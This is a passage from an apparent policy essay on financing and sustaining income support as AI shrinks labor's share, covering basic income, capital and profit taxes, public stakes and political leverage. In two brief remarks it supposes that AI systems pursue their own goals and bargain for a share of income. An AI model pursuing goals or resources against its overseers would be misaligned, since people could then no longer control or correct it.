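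Sanders's fund would initially pay out $350 billion, less than a tenth of the $3.6 trillion cost of a large UBI. The 20 million jobs alone would cost $1.5 trillion a year at $75,000 each. If Congress spent the entire $350 billion on these jobs, it could pay for about 4.7 million.

Sperling's argument has some support in American political history, since Congress has treated the Earned Income Tax Credit better than cash aid for parents without earnings. He also argues that extending benefits into the middle class would win much of the political support that advocates expect from universal payments. But the New Deal jobs programs he admires ended in 1942–43, when the war made them seem unnecessary, while Social Security survived.

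Sperling's plan depends on people continuing to prefer human carers and teachers even if machines can do much of the work. He thinks they will, and AI could make such workers more productive. People who could not take these jobs because of illness or their own caring duties would still need income from elsewhere. Amodei agrees that purpose is ultimately more important than money, but doubts that policy can provide it directly. He thinks governments can support people while society works out what they might do instead.

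### A negative income tax

Google DeepMind has published an essay favoring a negative income tax, which pays the most to people with no income and less as they earn more. Suppose the government guarantees an adult $20,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar she earns. If she earns $30,000, she gets $5,000 and has $35,000 in total. The payment stops once she earns $40,000. She always gains by earning more, unlike families under the Speenhamland scale.

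A UBI can produce the same incomes as a negative income tax. If every adult received $20,000 and paid a 50 percent tax on earnings, the person earning $30,000 would again end up with $35,000. But the UBI would send out $5.4 trillion a year to about 269 million adults and then collect much of it back, while the negative income tax would pay only the difference, so its budget would look much smaller.

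The main practical argument for the UBI is that it would already be arriving when someone lost her job, whereas a negative income tax based on last year's return could reach her many months late. Officials could adjust negative income tax payments monthly, but they would then need everyone to report earnings promptly, and poor people who did not might get nothing.

The United States tested negative income taxes in four experiments between 1968 and 1982. On average, husbands reduced their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. Those reductions were modest, but the families knew the payments would last only a few years, and most of the adults could still find jobs.

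## Raising the money when income goes to capital and a few firms

Governments would have to pay for any of these plans while wages, the source of much of their revenue, were shrinking. In 2023, American governments at all levels got 40 percent of their tax revenue from personal income tax and 23.5 percent from social security contributions, compared with OECD averages of 23.7 and 25.5 percent, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Corporate income tax supplied only 8.6 percent in the United States and an average of 11.9 percent across the OECD.

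Most personal income tax comes from employees' pay, but some falls on pensions, dividends and rents. Across 29 countries, the OECD (2025) finds that the tax raises an average of 8.6 percent of GDP, including 6.0 percent from employees' pay and about 0.5 percent from individuals' capital income. Social contributions average another 8.8 percent of GDP. Together, income tax on pay and social contributions make up roughly 44 percent of all tax revenue, but this estimate is imprecise because the averages cover different sets of countries.

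The US federal government depends more heavily on wages. Individual income and payroll taxes made up 84 percent of its revenue in 2024, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). But about a fifth of individual income tax comes from business and investment income, so *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts labor's share of federal revenue at about three quarters.

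### The budget condition

National income goes either to workers or to the owners of capital. If labor's share is s, capital's share is 1 − s. With an average tax rate of a on wages and k on capital income, the government collects a·s + k·(1 − s) as a share of national income. Without borrowing, this has to cover existing spending, g, and any new transfer, b:

a·s + k·(1 − s) = g + b

Taxes on consumption count toward a and k, since people pay them out of one kind of income or the other.

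Suppose a is 30 percent and g is 25 percent. A 30 percent wage tax is not extreme. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that income tax and social contributions took an average of 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a single worker on average pay. The table shows the capital income tax rate that would balance the budget.

| Labor share | With no new transfer | With a transfer of 15 percent of national income |
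|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 17.5 percent | 55 percent |
| 40 percent | 21.7 percent | 46.7 percent |
| 20 percent | 23.8 percent | 42.5 percent |

Dividing 15 percent of national income equally would give each person 15 percent of the average income. If that average were $80,000, roughly the American level, everyone would get $12,000 a year.

The transfer would require a lower tax rate on capital in the automated economy than it would today, because there would be twice as much capital income to tax. But governments would still have to raise the rate from its current 17.5 percent. If they didn't, and the labor share fell from 60 to 20 percent, revenue would drop to 20 percent of national income, which would not cover even existing spending.

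OECD countries now raise about 6 percent of GDP from taxes on corporate income, property and individuals' capital income. If capital receives 40 percent of income, that is an average tax rate of about 15 percent. The rate would have to nearly triple to reach 42.5 percent and apply to all capital income, including much that governments now exempt, such as returns on pension savings. The automated economy would have enough income to pay for the transfer, but collecting it would be harder.

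### How much growth would help

Revenue can rise in dollars while falling as a share of income. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that focuses on technology policy, calculates that US tax revenue would fall in dollars only if the labor share dropped from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year, and that even then growth would restore the lost revenue a year later. This is a good answer to fears about a slow decline in the labor share like the one since the 1950s, but it is less useful for judging whether a government could raise the extra revenue it would need if many people lost their jobs.

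The Yale Budget Lab estimated that rapid AI growth would add $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030 if labor's share of income falls, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). That is about $630 per resident, and the government already expects a $2.2 trillion deficit that year.

Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, offer a more optimistic simulation. In Australia, an extra 0.25 percentage points of growth a year would pay for the benefits needed after a 12.5-point rise in unemployment. However, the simulation assumes that revenue grows in proportion to GDP, which would not hold if most of the growth went to lightly taxed capital.

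Tax revenue also depends on how much companies charge for AI. Price and Suresh find that if a few monopolists own it, most of the wages it replaces become profits, and the government would need to roughly double corporate tax rates to tax those profits as heavily as it taxes labor. If companies instead sell AI at close to cost, competition could eliminate much of the profit. Consumers would gain if goods became cheaper, but the government would collect fewer dollars and still owe its old debts in full.

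### Which taxes keep working

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, analyze which taxes would work best as automation advances. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

Wage taxes are the first to fail as labor's share of income falls. A higher rate takes more of each dollar earned but discourages work, so revenue eventually peaks. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a wage tax can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly hours of work respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, but only 18 percent when the labor share is 20 percent. Raising that 18 percent would take a tax rate of 91 percent.

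As long as people consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. Introducing one is equivalent to taxing wages and taking a one-time share of existing wealth. With a 25 percent sales tax, someone with $100,000 in savings can buy only $80,000 worth of goods, as if the government had taken a fifth of her savings. But she faces the same tax whether she spends now or later, so it does not discourage her from saving. A tax on investment returns does discourage saving, because it reduces how much her savings grow. At 5 percent a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years, but a 40 percent tax on the returns reduces that to $243.

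A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to raise all current American tax revenue, and a rate of 60 percent to raise 40 percent of income, as in the example with the transfer. Many people would try to evade a tax this high. Where evasion limits consumption taxes, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on ordinary returns to capital as a second-best way to reduce inequality.

Consumption taxes also miss whatever the owners of AI do not spend. Further in the future, AI systems might reinvest nearly everything in more data centers and power plants. Taxing more now would then leave less to grow and be taxed later, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting a growing tree. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI-controlled capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. Under other standard assumptions it is about 11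 percent. The 4 percent figure assumes that the AI would spend the same fraction of its resources on its own goals whatever the tax, which is hard to know in advance.

Rent is attractive to tax at every stage because, by definition, taxing it does not stop anyone from investing. But rent is hard to recognize. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion in AI, nine lose everything, and the tenth gets back $110 billion. The winner seems to have earned an enormous rent, but the ten together made only 10 percent. If investors had expected a 90 percent tax on the winner's gain, with no refund for the losers, none of them would have invested. Norway avoids much of this problem with oil by letting companies deduct their investments, so that the state bears most of the cost.

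### Who would receive the income

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which production needs both machines and instructions from people or AI. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work stays scarce and well paid. Once AI can do all essential tasks, instructions become abundant because software can run on any suitable hardware. Chips and robots then limit production, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital.

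In this model, a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, raises money for a while, then less and less as software's share of income shrinks. Taxing capital and giving everyone a share of it both keep working.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. In its simulation, the owners of AI models keep charging well above cost and collect about 13 percent of national output indefinitely, so a tax on robots misses the most profitable part of the economy. The two economic models disagree because they make different assumptions about competition, and neither can show which assumption is right. A government that doesn't know which is right has a reason to tax profits broadly instead of taxing a single input.

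A tax on AI profits may also raise too little early on. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study an economy where a single company controls AI. At first its profits are too small to compensate the workers it displaces, so the government also has to tax people whose wages AI raises, such as machine-learning engineers. Later, a tax on the company's profits is enough. The monopolist also charges more than competing companies would, which slows displacement but leaves less income to share.

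### Why a fixed payment loses its meaning

Growiec and colleagues warn that a UBI set at a fixed amount of money would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. If average income grew 10 percent a year, the $12,000 payment that starts at 15 percent of average income would fall to 5.8 percent after ten years and 2.2 percent after twenty. Linking the payment to prices would protect what it buys, but recipients would still fall behind, as British pensioners did after 1980.

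Growiec and colleagues suggest linking the payment to total output or to capital income instead. Linking it to output keeps b constant in the budget condition, so growth alone would not force the government to change tax rates. Linking it to capital income passes every fall in profits on to recipients, unless the formula averages several years, as Alaska's does. They also expect capital owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income.

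Universal basic capital needs no such formula, because the income grows with the assets. But Growiec and colleagues would forbid people to sell their holdings or buy other people's, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Someone with an urgent debt could therefore not sell their holdings to pay it.

### AI profits compared with oil

Oil is the obvious precedent for taxing one industry very heavily, but AI differs from it in ways that mostly make collection harder.

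| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Under a particular country's land or seabed | Data centers have a location, but companies can register models and book profits elsewhere |
| Mobility | Companies must come to the oil | Companies can serve many customers from abroad and build the next data center in another country |
| Source of profits | Largely rent, where extraction is cheap | An uncertain mix of rent, reward for risk and ordinary returns |
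| Owner before the state's claim | In Norway and at Prudhoe Bay, the state | Private shareholders |
| Volatility | Prices swing, but unsold oil keeps in the ground | Share prices swing, and chips and models soon become obsolete |

Some AI developers do not yet make large profits. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, and had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A tax limited to companies that develop AI models could therefore miss much of the industry's current profit. Nvidia's results fit the prediction that income goes to scarce hardware, although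 competitors could still reduce its margins.

Heavy investment also delays tax revenue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Companies can deduct such spending from taxable profits, often faster than the equipment wears out. Korinek and Lockwood point out that when a company also deducts interest on its debt, its effective tax rate on a new investment can be negative.

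The Cato Institute (2026) objects that AI capital is too small a tax base and would shrink too quickly if taxed. It adds that taxes on capital end up falling on workers, because lower investment reduces productivity and wages. The second argument is reasonable while most people live on wages. It becomes weaker as labor's share of income falls, though slower growth would still leave less to distribute.

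Ownership is very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for public stock ownership in the United States is above 0.9, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution. They expect AI ownership to be even more concentrated, because training a leading model is so expensive that only a handful of companies can compete. Having few taxpayers would make auditing easier. But a budget that depended on five companies would be vulnerable if one failed, and those companies would have the money and the motive to fight the tax.

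Norway claimed the resources under its seabed in 1963, before anyone had found oil there, whereas today's AI companies already belong to people who paid for their shares. An unexpected one-time tax on existing wealth does no economic damage in theory, because the investment has already happened. But as Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge, such a tax resembles expropriation in practice, and investors would worry about a second one.

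The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in a 2026 scenario that countries agree to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and give everyone a share of the proceeds. The permits would give states something to sell, as oil does. Growiec and colleagues think this would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because companies pay before they build. But without an agreement among the main countries, companies could build where they didn't need a permit.

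### Taxing profits or holding shares

A state that takes 25 percent of a company's profits and refunds 25 percent of its losses is in much the same financial position as a nonvoting shareholder with a 25 percent stake. But the practical differences are large. Shares give the state a claim on profits booked abroad and can be valuable while a company is still losing money, whereas a profit tax raises nothing until the company makes a profit. A tax automatically covers new companies, while a fund that held only today's leaders could miss their successors.

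Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance against the loss of wage tax revenue, and Norway's fund already provides some of this insurance. But buying shares at the market price creates little new income. Suppose the US government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and bought AI shares that returned 7 percent. It would gain $30 billion a year, or about $88 per resident, and would lose money if the shares returned less than 4 percent. To gain much more, the government would have to get shares from companies for less than they are worth, and forcing companies to accept that would be a tax.

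The Sanders fund might have to sell shares to pay its dividend, losing the votes that come with them. The blogger Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, adds that if the state took half of each company to slow it down, the shares would be worth less from the start. Both points are persuasive against large, controlling stakes. A fund with many small holdings would largely avoid these problems but have little say over how the companies behaved.

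The state would also be regulating companies whose profits it needed. If a safety rule reduced a company's yearly profits by $10 billion, a government that owned half the company would lose $5 billion, while one that taxed its profits at 42.5 percent would lose $4.25 billion. So a heavy profit tax creates nearly the same financial conflict of interest as ownership. Ownership makes the conflict more visible, because a new rule can immediately lower the value of the public's shares. Norway's fund faces less of a conflict because it invests abroad, mostly in companies that Norway does not regulate. The United States could not copy this for AI, since it is home to most of the leading AI companies.

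### Countries with no leading AI company

A country that imports AI may be unable to tax much of the income that AI generates. In the budget example with a labor share of 20 percent, suppose that 30 percent of capital income went to foreigners the government could not tax. The tax rate needed on the remaining capital income would rise from 42.5 to about 61 percent.

Wossnig's simulation treats Britain as such a country. Suppose a British subsidiary earns £100 million, spends £60 million on staff and computing, and pays its American parent £40 million to license the model. The subsidiary reports no profit, so it owes no corporate tax. A 10 percent levy on its revenue would raise £10 million, and a 30 percent withholding tax, taken from the license fee as it left the country, would raise £12 million.

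| Policy in the simulation | Revenue from capital, percent of output | Foreign-owned share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69 percent |
| 15 percent tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64 percent |
| 10 percent levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51 percent |
| 30 percent withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40 percent |

Foreign ownership rises so far because the AI companies use their income to buy British assets. The simulation probably exaggerates this because it has no foreign trade, which leaves the companies nothing else to spend the money on. Real companies could move it to their home countries. The size of the income is also an assumption. The ranking of the taxes is more reliable, since it depends mainly on whether each tax applies to the license fee.

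Neither effective tax would be easy to use. Tax treaties limit withholding rates, and Britain's digital services tax, at only 2 percent, has already angered the US government. A company with no serious competitors might also pass part of the levy on to its British customers by raising prices.

Most rich countries other than the United States have a value-added tax, which supplies about a fifth of tax revenue on average and can apply to AI services from abroad. Its revenue depends on what residents spend, however, so it would fall if they lost their wages and nothing replaced that income. Land and electricity are easier to tax than software because officials can locate and measure them. But natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, according to an estimate that Growiec and colleagues cite, and a heavy electricity tax could lead companies to build new data centers elsewhere.

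Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues warn that AI could eliminate jobs in one country while the profits go to companies in another. Small countries have less leverage over multinational companies and usually pay more to borrow. In the researchers' simulation, paying workers $1,000 a month was hardest to afford in the OECD countries with the lowest income per person. Poorer countries outside the OECD would have even more trouble.

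A country without an AI industry can still own part of foreign AI companies, as Norway does through its oil fund, but it needs savings to invest. Growiec and colleagues describe another option, in which companies contribute to a public capital fund according to their sales in each country. That would give countries that import AI a claim on foreign companies, if the companies' home governments tolerated it.

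Payments could also cross borders directly, and some writers have called for a global basic income. Most current plans are national. The Sanders fund, for example, would pay only people in America. Official aid from rich countries came to about $212 billion in 2024, or roughly $30 for each person in low- and middle-income countries. The United States helps finance the payments in the Marshall Islands, but those are closer to compensation than aid.

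## Whether governments would keep paying people whose work they do not need

A government that managed to tax AI might still spend the money on something other than its citizens. Pensions, unemployment insurance and the vote spread while governments and employers needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight. AI could end that need, and some writers expect that the payments would then stop.

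### The argument from lost leverage

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this case in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation", a passage that Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, quote and dispute. The argument runs roughly as follows:

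1. Governments and employers granted benefits because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI could do the work, bring in the revenue and do the fighting.
3. Nothing else would give governments a strong enough reason to pay.
4. Existing benefits would therefore shrink, and people displaced by AI might never get new ones.

The claim about what AI could do is a forecast, which history can't test. The claims about why governments pay are easier to check.

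Drago and Laine compare the future with today's rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil. Better schools don't bring in more oil money, so rulers gain little by building them. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken rulers' reasons to invest in people more than oil does, because oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

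*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, slightly over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, yet 109 of every 1,000 infants there died in 2010. Each country had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. *The Intelligence Curse* takes the comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers of oil states pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Resource income lets rulers neglect their people, but some still have reasons to provide for them.

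The pessimists also make an exception for established democracies. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already quite democratic avoided this. Drago and Laine accept that Norway avoided it through good government. So for a country like Norway, the disagreement is mostly about whether democracy would last once the state no longer needed its citizens' work.

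### Payments to people who do not work

Governments already pay many people whose labor they don't need. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. Autocracies also pay pensions, and English parishes supported widows and the very old long before farmers had a use for winter relief. In Kuwait and Qatar, citizens receive most of the public benefits even though foreigners do most of the work.

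A pessimist can reply that governments created most of these programs while they needed labor, and that most recipients are former workers or workers' parents. A pension promises today's workers income in retirement and relieves them of supporting their own parents. Neither reason would persuade the owners of an automated economy, who would never expect to need the payment themselves.

People who have never been able to work are a better test. In the United States, Supplemental Security Income pays disabled people with low incomes even if they have no work record. Its maximum for one person in 2026 is $994 a month, less than half the average retired worker's Social Security benefit. The payment rises with prices, but Congress has not raised the $2,000 limit on a single recipient's savings since 1989. The program has lasted for half a century even though most of its recipients did not earn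 their benefits, which counts against the claim that governments pay only people who are useful to them. It also suggests that people who have not earned benefits get less than those who have, and under stricter rules.

Even this program depends on taxpayers who mostly work and know they could become disabled. No country has yet had a majority of adults living on transfers from a minority who owned nearly everything.

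Trammell and Ho suggest why owners might still pay taxes that support people whose work they do not need. A rich person who refuses to pay tax today faces courts and police funded by everyone else's taxes, and the others keep paying because they would face the same treatment. Each owner therefore has a reason to pay as long as they expect the others to continue, whether or not the recipients' work is useful. This could fail if a shock changed those expectations or if the owners agreed to stop paying.

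### What voters could still do

Goldstein and Salib's main reply to the pessimists is that voters don't want to starve. If AI displaced most workers, most voters would need support, and politicians would have to satisfy them to win elections. They add that private favors are a poor way to win millions of votes, much as Lizzeri and Persico argued about nineteenth-century Britain.

They also think the comparison with rentier states is mistaken. The pessimists draw on the work of Hazem Beblawi, who used the term for states living on income from abroad that only a few citizens help earn. A state that taxed privately owned AI at home would still depend on its own citizens, because the owners could refuse to pay or shut down production. Redistribution would also let other people buy shares, so more citizens would have this power.

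This answer works only if ownership is already broad. If a few people own the AI, the power to shut it down gives leverage only to them, not to displaced workers. Goldstein and Salib respond that a single dominant company would be politically easy to expropriate, since almost every voter would gain. That assumes the company couldn't move or use its wealth to influence the decision.

Support may also be hard to win before displacement becomes widespread. If 15 percent of adults have lost their work and 60 percent still have jobs, the displaced are a minority asking workers for money, as were the American parents without earnings who lost their right to cash aid in 1996. Other voters may be more sympathetic than this comparison suggests. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political economist Andrew Hall cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg in which people judged the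 national economy by how others like themselves were doing. Someone who still has a job may vote differently if her neighbors or adult children can't find work.

Voters who feel threatened by automation may also want something other than transfers. Earlier waves of automation increased support for right-wing populist parties, many of which did not favor a larger welfare state. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) looks for an explanation in what people get from their jobs besides money, using a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the study.

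About a quarter of the workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay, and they supported redistribution most strongly. Among the rest, who cared more about purpose, company or status, expecting AI to damage jobs in their industry was associated with a sharper increase in the belief that politics is "rigged". Most of the workers overall said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it.

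These answers concern a hypothetical offer, and the political results are correlations, but they give a reason to doubt that displaced voters would simply demand a check. Some might prefer a party that promises to punish AI companies or bring the old jobs back.

People who cannot vote in rich democracies would have less protection. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* predicts that electoral competition will spread the gains within those countries, but finds little precedent for large, sustained transfers to poor ones. It also predicts that voters will become less willing to admit immigrants once the economy no longer needs their labor. If that is right, electoral competition would not protect most of the world's people.

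### When revolt becomes less likely to succeed

Drago and Laine expect governments with advanced AI to detect nearly all serious threats, and think cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich share income because the poor might revolt, so they would lose that reason to share if a revolt could not succeed.

In the earlier example, 80 poor people earn 50 a year each and 20 rich people earn 300. A successful revolution would give each poor person 62.5. If a failed one would leave each of them with 30 a year from then on, and the chance of success is p, revolting is worth 62.5p + 30(1 − p) to each poor person. The table shows the tax that would make a permanent deal just as attractive, with the revenue shared equally among everyone.

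| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Value of revolting to each poor person | Tax needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 62.5 | 25 percent |
| 80 percent | 56.0 | 12 percent |
| 65 percent | 51.1 | About 2 percent |
| 50 percent | 46.3 | None |

Below about 62 percent, the poor do better to keep their 50 than to revolt, so the rich no longer have to share anything.

As the poor's chance of success falls, the rich can stop offering anything binding, such as the vote, before they can stop offering money. When success is certain, the poor accept payments made only in threatening years if they expect to be able to threaten again in at least 58 percent of later years. When the chance of success is 80 percent, 22 percent of later years is enough. At 65 percent, they accept a single payment even if they never expect another opportunity to threaten, because getting 70 for one year and 50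 from then on is worth a steady 52, more than the 51.1 they could expect from carrying out the threat.

Suppose everyone can see that revolt will become much harder within ten years. People who can still revolt should then put little value on a promise of later payments, which the rich will soon have no reason to keep, and hold out for something the rich can't withdraw. The rich gain by stalling until revolt is harder. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which presents a related model, calls the welfare state a "commitment technology" because writing a concession into voting rights or a constitution can preserve it after the danger has passed.

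But the original model assumes that the rich can't take the vote back. Many revolutions succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and a government with a robot army might be able to cancel an election as easily as a payment. An early commitment would then help only if something besides fear of revolt enforced it, such as independent courts, rival parties or shares that the government did not control.

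New weapons have changed the balance of power between rulers and the population before. *The Intelligence Curse* takes an example from MacInnes and colleagues (2024), in which scarce bronze could arm only a small elite of charioteers, and power became centralized. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. Drago and Laine fear that AI will centralize power, as bronze did.

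Goldstein and Salib are less sure that revolt will become harder, because new technology may also put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach and give leaders more to fear. They add that AI systems used to suppress a population might have their own goals and want a share of the income too. Both are possible, but neither gives people much reason to expect that payments will continue. A government afraid that any citizen could build a terrible weapon might watch everyone more closely instead of paying them, and AI systems bargaining for themselves could compete with people for the same money.

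### Could growth make the payments too cheap to refuse?

The Argument points out that automation would weaken two familiar objections to generous benefits. If the economy doesn't need people's work, it loses little when benefits discourage them from working. And if output rises sharply, the same benefits take a smaller share of it. Paying every American the average Social Security benefit of $24,900 a year would take about 31 percent of an average income of $80,000. If average income grew eightfold, the same payment would take about 4 percent.

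At that price, even a mild preference for not seeing neighbors destitute might be enough to keep governments paying. But countries haven't always paid more generously as they grew richer. In England and Wales, poor relief fell as a share of national income during the nineteenth century, while national income grew.

Drago and Laine answer that greed and competition between states have no natural stopping point. A country that taxed AI to pay its citizens could fall behind one that invested everything in more data centers, and might then have to cut the payments to keep up.

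The competitive disadvantage of paying citizens depends on the size of the payment. Suppose a fully automated economy grows 20 percent a year if it reinvests all its income, and proportionally less if it reinvests less. A country that gave its citizens 4 percent of income would grow 19.2 percent a year, and after 20 years its economy would be about an eighth smaller than that of a rival that gave nothing. A country that gave 30 percent would grow 14 percent a year and end up little more than a third of the rival's size. Competition is therefore a weak argument against a basic payment in a very rich economy, and a stronger one against equal shares. Competitive pressure would be most severe early on, when the economy was still small and even a basic payment took a large share of income.

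### Acting early or waiting for organized demand

AI companies have begun to propose ways of sharing the gains before most people have lost anything. Hall argues that such plans will fail because affected groups win lasting settlements by fighting for them. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from the Townsend clubs, the populist senator Huey Long and strikers. Hall thinks the public would see a plan from the companies causing the harm as an opening offer. He also expects real job losses to lead people to demand far more than the companies have suggested, including bans on AI in some industries.

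The history partly supports Hall. The Townsend clubs helped get a pension law through Congress, although the large sit-down strikes he mentions came in 1936–37, after it had passed. Norway is an important exception, because it claimed its seabed before anyone had found oil there and created its fund six years before making a deposit, without an organized group of recipients demanding either. This is evidence that governments can act early. But an elected parliament and government made those decisions, not the oil companies, so Norway's example does little to answer Hall's doubts about plans written by companies.

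People who want to act sooner fear that organized groups will have lost their power by the time the harm is obvious. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI use while they still have an incentive to. Paolo Natali argues in *Who Should Own the Robots?* (The New Republic, 2026) that AI is eliminating jobs before the people in them see themselves as a group with shared interests. Programmers, for example, have rarely joined unions. Natali wants displaced workers to own part of the capital that replaces them.

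Recent strikes by screenwriters and dockworkers support the point about leverage, because both groups could stop work that their employers still needed. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting in 2023, after nearly five months on strike. Dockworkers who struck the following year won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the complete ban on automation they wanted.

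Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly and completely AI would replace people. If it displaced a tenth of workers over twenty years, the displaced would have time to organize, and most other workers could still strike. Hall's approach would then be reasonable and would avoid committing money to a problem that might turn out differently. If AI could replace nearly everyone within a few years, waiting for an organized movement might take so long that strikes no longer worked.

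Hall does recommend some preparation, including better measurement of job losses and commitments that companies make now but that take effect only if unemployment reaches a set level. Companies might agree because they think they will probably never have to pay. People would get the money without needing leverage at the time. But whoever made the promise could cancel it before it took effect, or ignore it afterward, as Alaska's legislators have done with the dividend formula. The commitment therefore needs a contract or law that someone else can enforce.

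### How quickly governments have responded before

Hall estimates that the adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century. If Amodei is right that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years, governments would have far less time. Most of the lasting programs in the historical record took more than five years to establish.

| Event | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
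| Power looms wove more than half of Britain's cotton cloth by 1832 | National old-age pension passed in 1908 | 76 years |
| Oil companies found Norway's first big field in 1969 | First deposit in the oil fund in 1996 | 27 years |
| The Depression began in the United States in 1929 | Social Security Act in 1935, first monthly pensions in 1940 | 6 years to the law, 11 to the pensions |
| Pandemic layoffs began in the United States in March 2020 | An extra $600 a week in unemployment benefits | Weeks to the law, but the payments lapsed after four months |

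Britain passed its pension law in 1908, after the weavers displaced by the power loom had died, and the law was not a response to the loom. The comparison therefore gives even less reason to hope that help would reach workers displaced by AI in time.

Governments can now act much faster than in 1832 because they have tax offices and benefit records and can pay money directly into people's bank accounts. The 2020 payments suggest that sending money quickly is no longer the main obstacle. But Congress agreed to them so readily partly because people expected the emergency to end. A permanent payment would require agreement on who should pay for it, and reaching that agreement has usually been the slowest step.

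If AI displaced workers quickly, the response could still begin with emergency payments, followed by a fight over whether to renew them. Recipients would be in a stronger position than in 2021 if most were still out of work when the payments were due to expire. British governments in the 1920s renewed such payments for a decade before imposing a means test.

### What people are asking for now

In the OECD's 2024 Risks That Matter survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries, about 35 percent thought AI was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. The share was similar among people with little education and people with degrees. It was more than half in Turkey and South Korea and around a fifth in Austria and Estonia.

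The survey also asked which policies people would support to deal with technological change. The figures below are estimates adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics.

| Policy | Support among people who fear losing work to AI | Support among people who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on robots | About 60 percent | About 47 percent |
| Universal basic income | About 55 percent | About 50 percent |
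| Higher unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Nearly half, slightly lower |
| Adult training | About 53 percent | Over 60 percent |

Fear of AI affects support for taxing robots much more than support for a basic income. People who think many welfare recipients don't deserve their benefits are more likely to favor robot taxes and training, and less likely to favor a basic income or higher unemployment benefits. A politician could therefore build a broader coalition around protecting jobs than around replacing wages. Fear of AI adds less support for new benefits in countries that already spend heavily on welfare, perhaps because people there feel better protected.

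The survey can't show that AI caused any of these preferences, because earlier rounds did not include the same questions. Respondents in this round also did not have to choose between a basic income and lower taxes.

Supporting a policy in a survey is also different from choosing a candidate because of it. In May 2026, Hall reported that AI was not among Americans' 20 most important issues, and that at most 1 percent had named it the most important in an open-ended Fox News poll. He predicted a real backlash only if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and people blamed AI. He admits that the two-point threshold is a guess, based partly on estimates that each one-point rise in unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote.

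Radical proposals came sooner than this timetable implied. Sanders introduced his bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies only a month later, when there was still no sign of AI displacing workers across the economy. More than two thirds of Americans in one poll liked the idea.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Harvard's Ash Center based its overview of what the elections mean for technology policy on local ballot measures and proposals from newly elected officials, but these are limited evidence of why people across the country voted as they did. Large-scale job loss was also still a forecast, so the elections are weak evidence of what voters would demand if it happened.
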